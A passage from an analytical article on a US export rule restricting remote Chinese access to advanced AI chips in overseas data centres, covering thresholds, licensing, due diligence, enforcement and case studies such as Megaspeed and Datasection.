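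TPP measures speed, so it does not depend on the length of the rental. A cluster has the same TPP whether a customer rents it for one week or three years, although the three-year customer can do about 150 times as much computing.

### Linked data centres

An operator cannot stay below the threshold by dividing one customer's servers between connected buildings. The rule adds up the computing power in "linked data centers", which are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

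Adding linked sites together is a sensible answer to evasion, but it could also catch operators that were not trying to evade the rules. A cloud company with 20 linked sites might rent 40 H100s at each to Chinese companies. No site would come near the threshold, but the total of 800 chips would exceed it, and shipments to all 20 sites might need licences. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to work out whether BIS would add them together, and to consider keeping the servers for these customers separate. It regards the threshold and the method of adding up as key issues for industry comments.

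In its introduction to the rule, BIS does not make clear whether several small Chinese customers count together. It refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in another to computing power for "companies". A cautious operator would keep a combined running total for these customers.

The rule is weaker against a customer that spreads its orders among unrelated operators. The customer could rent 700 H100s from each of five companies, 3,500 in all, without any single order reaching the threshold, and no company would know about the other orders. Chips split up this way would be more useful for running finished models than for training a large one.

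### The exception for recommender systems

The rule requires no licence for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products an online shop displays or the next video on a social media feed. BIS reasons that these do not pose the same threat to national security as the systems it wants to control.

The exception matters because some of the largest Chinese renters of chips run this kind of business. ByteDance recommends videos, Alibaba recommends goods, and Tencent recommends posts and advertisements. All three also develop large language models, and a customer could use the same cluster to run recommendations during the day and train them at night.

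The exception depends on trust more than any other part of the rule does, because an operator usually cannot see what its customers are computing and would have to rely largely on their descriptions. It could compare a customer's description with the pattern of use. Recommending videos produces traffic that rises and falls with the audience, while training keeps thousands of chips busy at the same level for weeks. But a recommender system also has to be trained, and this can look much like training any other model.

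### Licences for five countries

The second part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is, because BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion in these countries. The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

This requirement applies regardless of what the exporter knows. A seller that ships to Malaysia without a licence has broken the rules even if it believed that its buyer had no Chinese customers. Because the seller must apply for a licence, BIS can question the buyer before the chips leave, which it could not do when such sales needed no application.

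Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement, as long as the party shipping the chips reports to BIS. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). They should give BIS a record of the chips that American companies receive in the five countries.

The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors, which have to wait for a licence even if they have no Chinese customers. But the exemption does not cover the licence requirement in section 744.24. If an American company rents more than 12 million TPP to ByteDance in Malaysia, its suppliers need a licence for that data centre, as any other company's suppliers would.

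### What an operator must find out

BIS requires data centres, foreign chip factories and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence on their customers". These checks must cover "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country.

The licence requirement depends on where the customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, but the due diligence covers any ownership or control. A Singapore start-up in which a Shenzhen investor holds 15 percent would not normally have a Chinese parent, yet the operator would still have to ask about the stake. It would also have to ask about individual owners, such as the businessman behind the invented Cedar Group, even though his nationality does not determine whether a licence is needed.

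In practice, an operator needs answers to four questions about each large account:

- Where does the customer have its headquarters, and where does its ultimate parent?
- Does anyone in an arms-embargoed country own part of the customer or control it in some other way?
- Is the customer renting for itself or for someone else, and if so, for whom?
- How much computing power will it use, at which sites, and for what?

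The operator also needs to ask again when the customer expands its order or changes owners, because later changes of use can require a licence. A supplier needs to know only whether the data centre provides more than 12 million TPP to companies of the kind the rule covers, and the operator can tell it that without naming them.

BIS's summary does not define robust due diligence. Under BIS's general guidance, a company that sees no red flag may rely on a customer's statements unless a provision of the EAR requires more. The new rule appears to be such a provision, so a signed statement alone would be a weak defence for a large account. Registry extracts for each company in the chain, audited accounts and proof of who pays the invoices would be better evidence. An operator could also require its resellers to disclose their large clients, and could reserve the right to end the service if an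 answer is false.

A customer that refuses to answer is a simpler problem. BIS's 2025 guidance already treats a refusal to disclose a headquarters or parent as a red flag. The operator then has to find the information elsewhere, turn the customer away or apply for a licence. If it does none of these and the customer proves to be Chinese, investigators can treat the unanswered question as evidence that the operator knew. The refusal does not itself make the rental illegal, and an operator that needs the revenue might be tempted to take the risk.

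The operator keeps the customer's answers in its own files and may pass a summary to its supplier. BIS receives more information in a licence application, but US law generally keeps applications confidential. Shareholders, journalists and the rest of the public therefore learn nothing from the process. Other suppliers don't either, so two chip sellers could each spend weeks investigating the same customer.

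### Services that began before the rule

Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". BIS could presumably refuse them later licences or put them on the Entity List. A separate provision gives some shipments already on their way 30 days to arrive.

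BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and may change the threshold or the treatment of linked sites in response. An operator that waits for the outcome will have at most 29 days left to get a licence. Operators can mark part of a comment as confidential business information, which lets them describe their customers to BIS without naming them in public.

In the rule, BIS also comments on the legal status of earlier arrangements in which Chinese companies used chips remotely. Morrison Foerster calls these assertions "significant but contestable". The dispute could affect whether investigators look into operators' contracts with Chinese customers they accepted in 2024 or 2025.

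The operators' best argument is that BIS had twice advised that supplying computing power was not subject to the EAR. The threat of future restrictions also fits this view better, because it concerns what operators do from now on. But the opinions concerned the service, not the hardware, and they would not protect an operator that obtained its chips with a false statement or one that knew its customer was working on weapons.

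### Whether BIS can enforce the rule

The rule had been long awaited, but the final decision to issue it came quickly. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the rule could help the department answer its critics. Dille's (2026) *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* describes it as the first policy response to the scandal involving Jensen Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive a few days earlier. BIS used its powers under the Export Control Reform Act to put the 132-page text into force without asking for comments first.

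The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also distanced itself from the text, stating in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The Treasury's long experience with ownership rules in sanctions may have improved the text, but BIS has to process the applications and investigate violations.

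John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the rule as "an important step", according to the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) raises doubts about BIS's capacity, the cost of compliance and the choice of countries.

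The doubts about capacity are well founded. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist noted in a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that BIS had only one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Four of the five countries that now need licences are in that region. BIS has asked for more staff since then, but even five officers could not regularly visit every large data centre there. In August 2025 Reuters reported that thousands of licence applications were also waiting, and that an official had called the backlog the longest in more than 30 years.

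More staff would solve only part of the problem, because inspectors can see which machines are in a building but not who logs in to them. To check an operator's answers, BIS would need contracts, invoices and access logs, and it cannot compel a company in Osaka to produce these as easily as one in California. It can refuse to license more chips for an operator that will not cooperate, which is a strong sanction against a growing company but has little effect on one that already has all the chips it wants.

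BIS also wants help from other governments. It says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. Singapore, which does not enforce other countries' export controls, would have to consider how much inaction Washington might treat as tolerance.

The choice of countries is easier to defend for Southeast Asia than for Brazil. Megaspeed had subsidiaries in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia as well as its head office in Singapore, but there is no comparable reason in the three incidents here to include Brazil. C4ADS found that diverted Nvidia chips had passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. The rule restored an earlier licence requirement for Vietnam, but India is not among the five additions. A smuggler can set up in a new country within weeks. The commerce secretary can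 respond fairly quickly by adding countries, but only after someone notices that the trade has moved.

### Early effects on the market

AsiaOne reports that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving some of their planned 2027 spending to Chinese suppliers, which is the clearest sign so far that the rule is having an effect. The amounts could still change, particularly if BIS grants licences freely.

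Supporters of the rule wanted this kind of shift, provided that Chinese suppliers could not replace all the lost capacity. If they can, American companies will have lost sales for little benefit, and the United States would lose some of the leverage that Egan and Heim saw in rented chips.

The rule's effect on operators depends on their customers. An operator that serves only Japanese or European companies has more paperwork but little reason to fear a refusal. One that depends on a single Chinese client must obtain a licence, find new customers for thousands of chips or risk being cut off from new hardware.

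### Megaspeed, Indosat and Datasection under the rule

All the clusters in the three incidents for which figures are available were far above the threshold.

| Cluster | Chips | Approximate TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indosat, used by INF Tech | 2,304 Blackwell chips | 83 million | 7 |
| Datasection, Osaka | 5,000 B200s | 180 million | 15 |
| Datasection, Sydney | 10,000 B300s | 540 to 600 million | 45 to 50 |
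| Megaspeed, capacity reserved by Apex | About 44,000, if each of the 615 systems holds 72 | 1.6 billion | 130 |

If the rule had been in force in 2024, Megaspeed's suppliers would have needed a licence for every shipment to its sites in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, regardless of who owned Swiftdata. BIS could have asked about Swiftdata's owners before approving any licence. Megaspeed would also have had to disclose its dealings with Apex, whose ultimate parent, Alibaba, has its headquarters in China.

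The rule would have done less about the servers that reporters traced to Shanghai and Inner Mongolia. It was already illegal to send them there without a licence. A buyer willing to lie about where its servers were going would probably also lie about who was renting them, and could still deceive an inspector with a dummy server.

Nvidia's sales to Aivres in California remain domestic and need no licence. Aivres's exports to Indosat now need one, because the servers were going to Indonesia and Indosat has no American parent. INF Tech's use of the servers would also need a licence, because the company is based in Shanghai and develops AI for finance and healthcare, which is not obviously a recommender system. Of the transactions in the three incidents, INF Tech's use is the closest to what BIS designed the rule to catch. Indosat would have had little trouble identifying its customer. If the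 arrangement was still running when the rule took effect, it needs a licence by 17 February.

RiCloud AI has its office in San Jose, so it could argue that it is headquartered in the United States and that its shipments to Indonesia fall under the exemption from the five-country requirement for American companies. It would still need a licence under the headquarters test, because its parent, Yuxing InfoTech, is in Shenzhen. For the same reason, a foreign data centre that rents servers to RiCloud must count it as a Chinese customer. However, if RiCloud runs the servers in San Jose, it can rent them to anyone in China without a licence under section 744.24.

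Whether Datasection needs a licence depends on the client behind its reseller, NowNaw, because Japan and Australia are not on the list of five countries and Datasection has no known Chinese parent. The Financial Times reported that the client is Tencent. If so, Datasection would need a licence to go on providing the service that began in 2025, and its suppliers would need one for further chips, because both clusters are far above the threshold and the rule also covers indirect access through a reseller. Tencent could try to rely on the recommender exception for part of the work, but Datasection would then have to find out what the chips were being used for.

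Datasection could meet all these obligations without telling its shareholders who the client is. If BIS refused a licence, they might still notice the effect on sales, because the Tokyo exchange's rules would require Datasection to publish a new forecast if it expected sales to fall by 10 percent or more.
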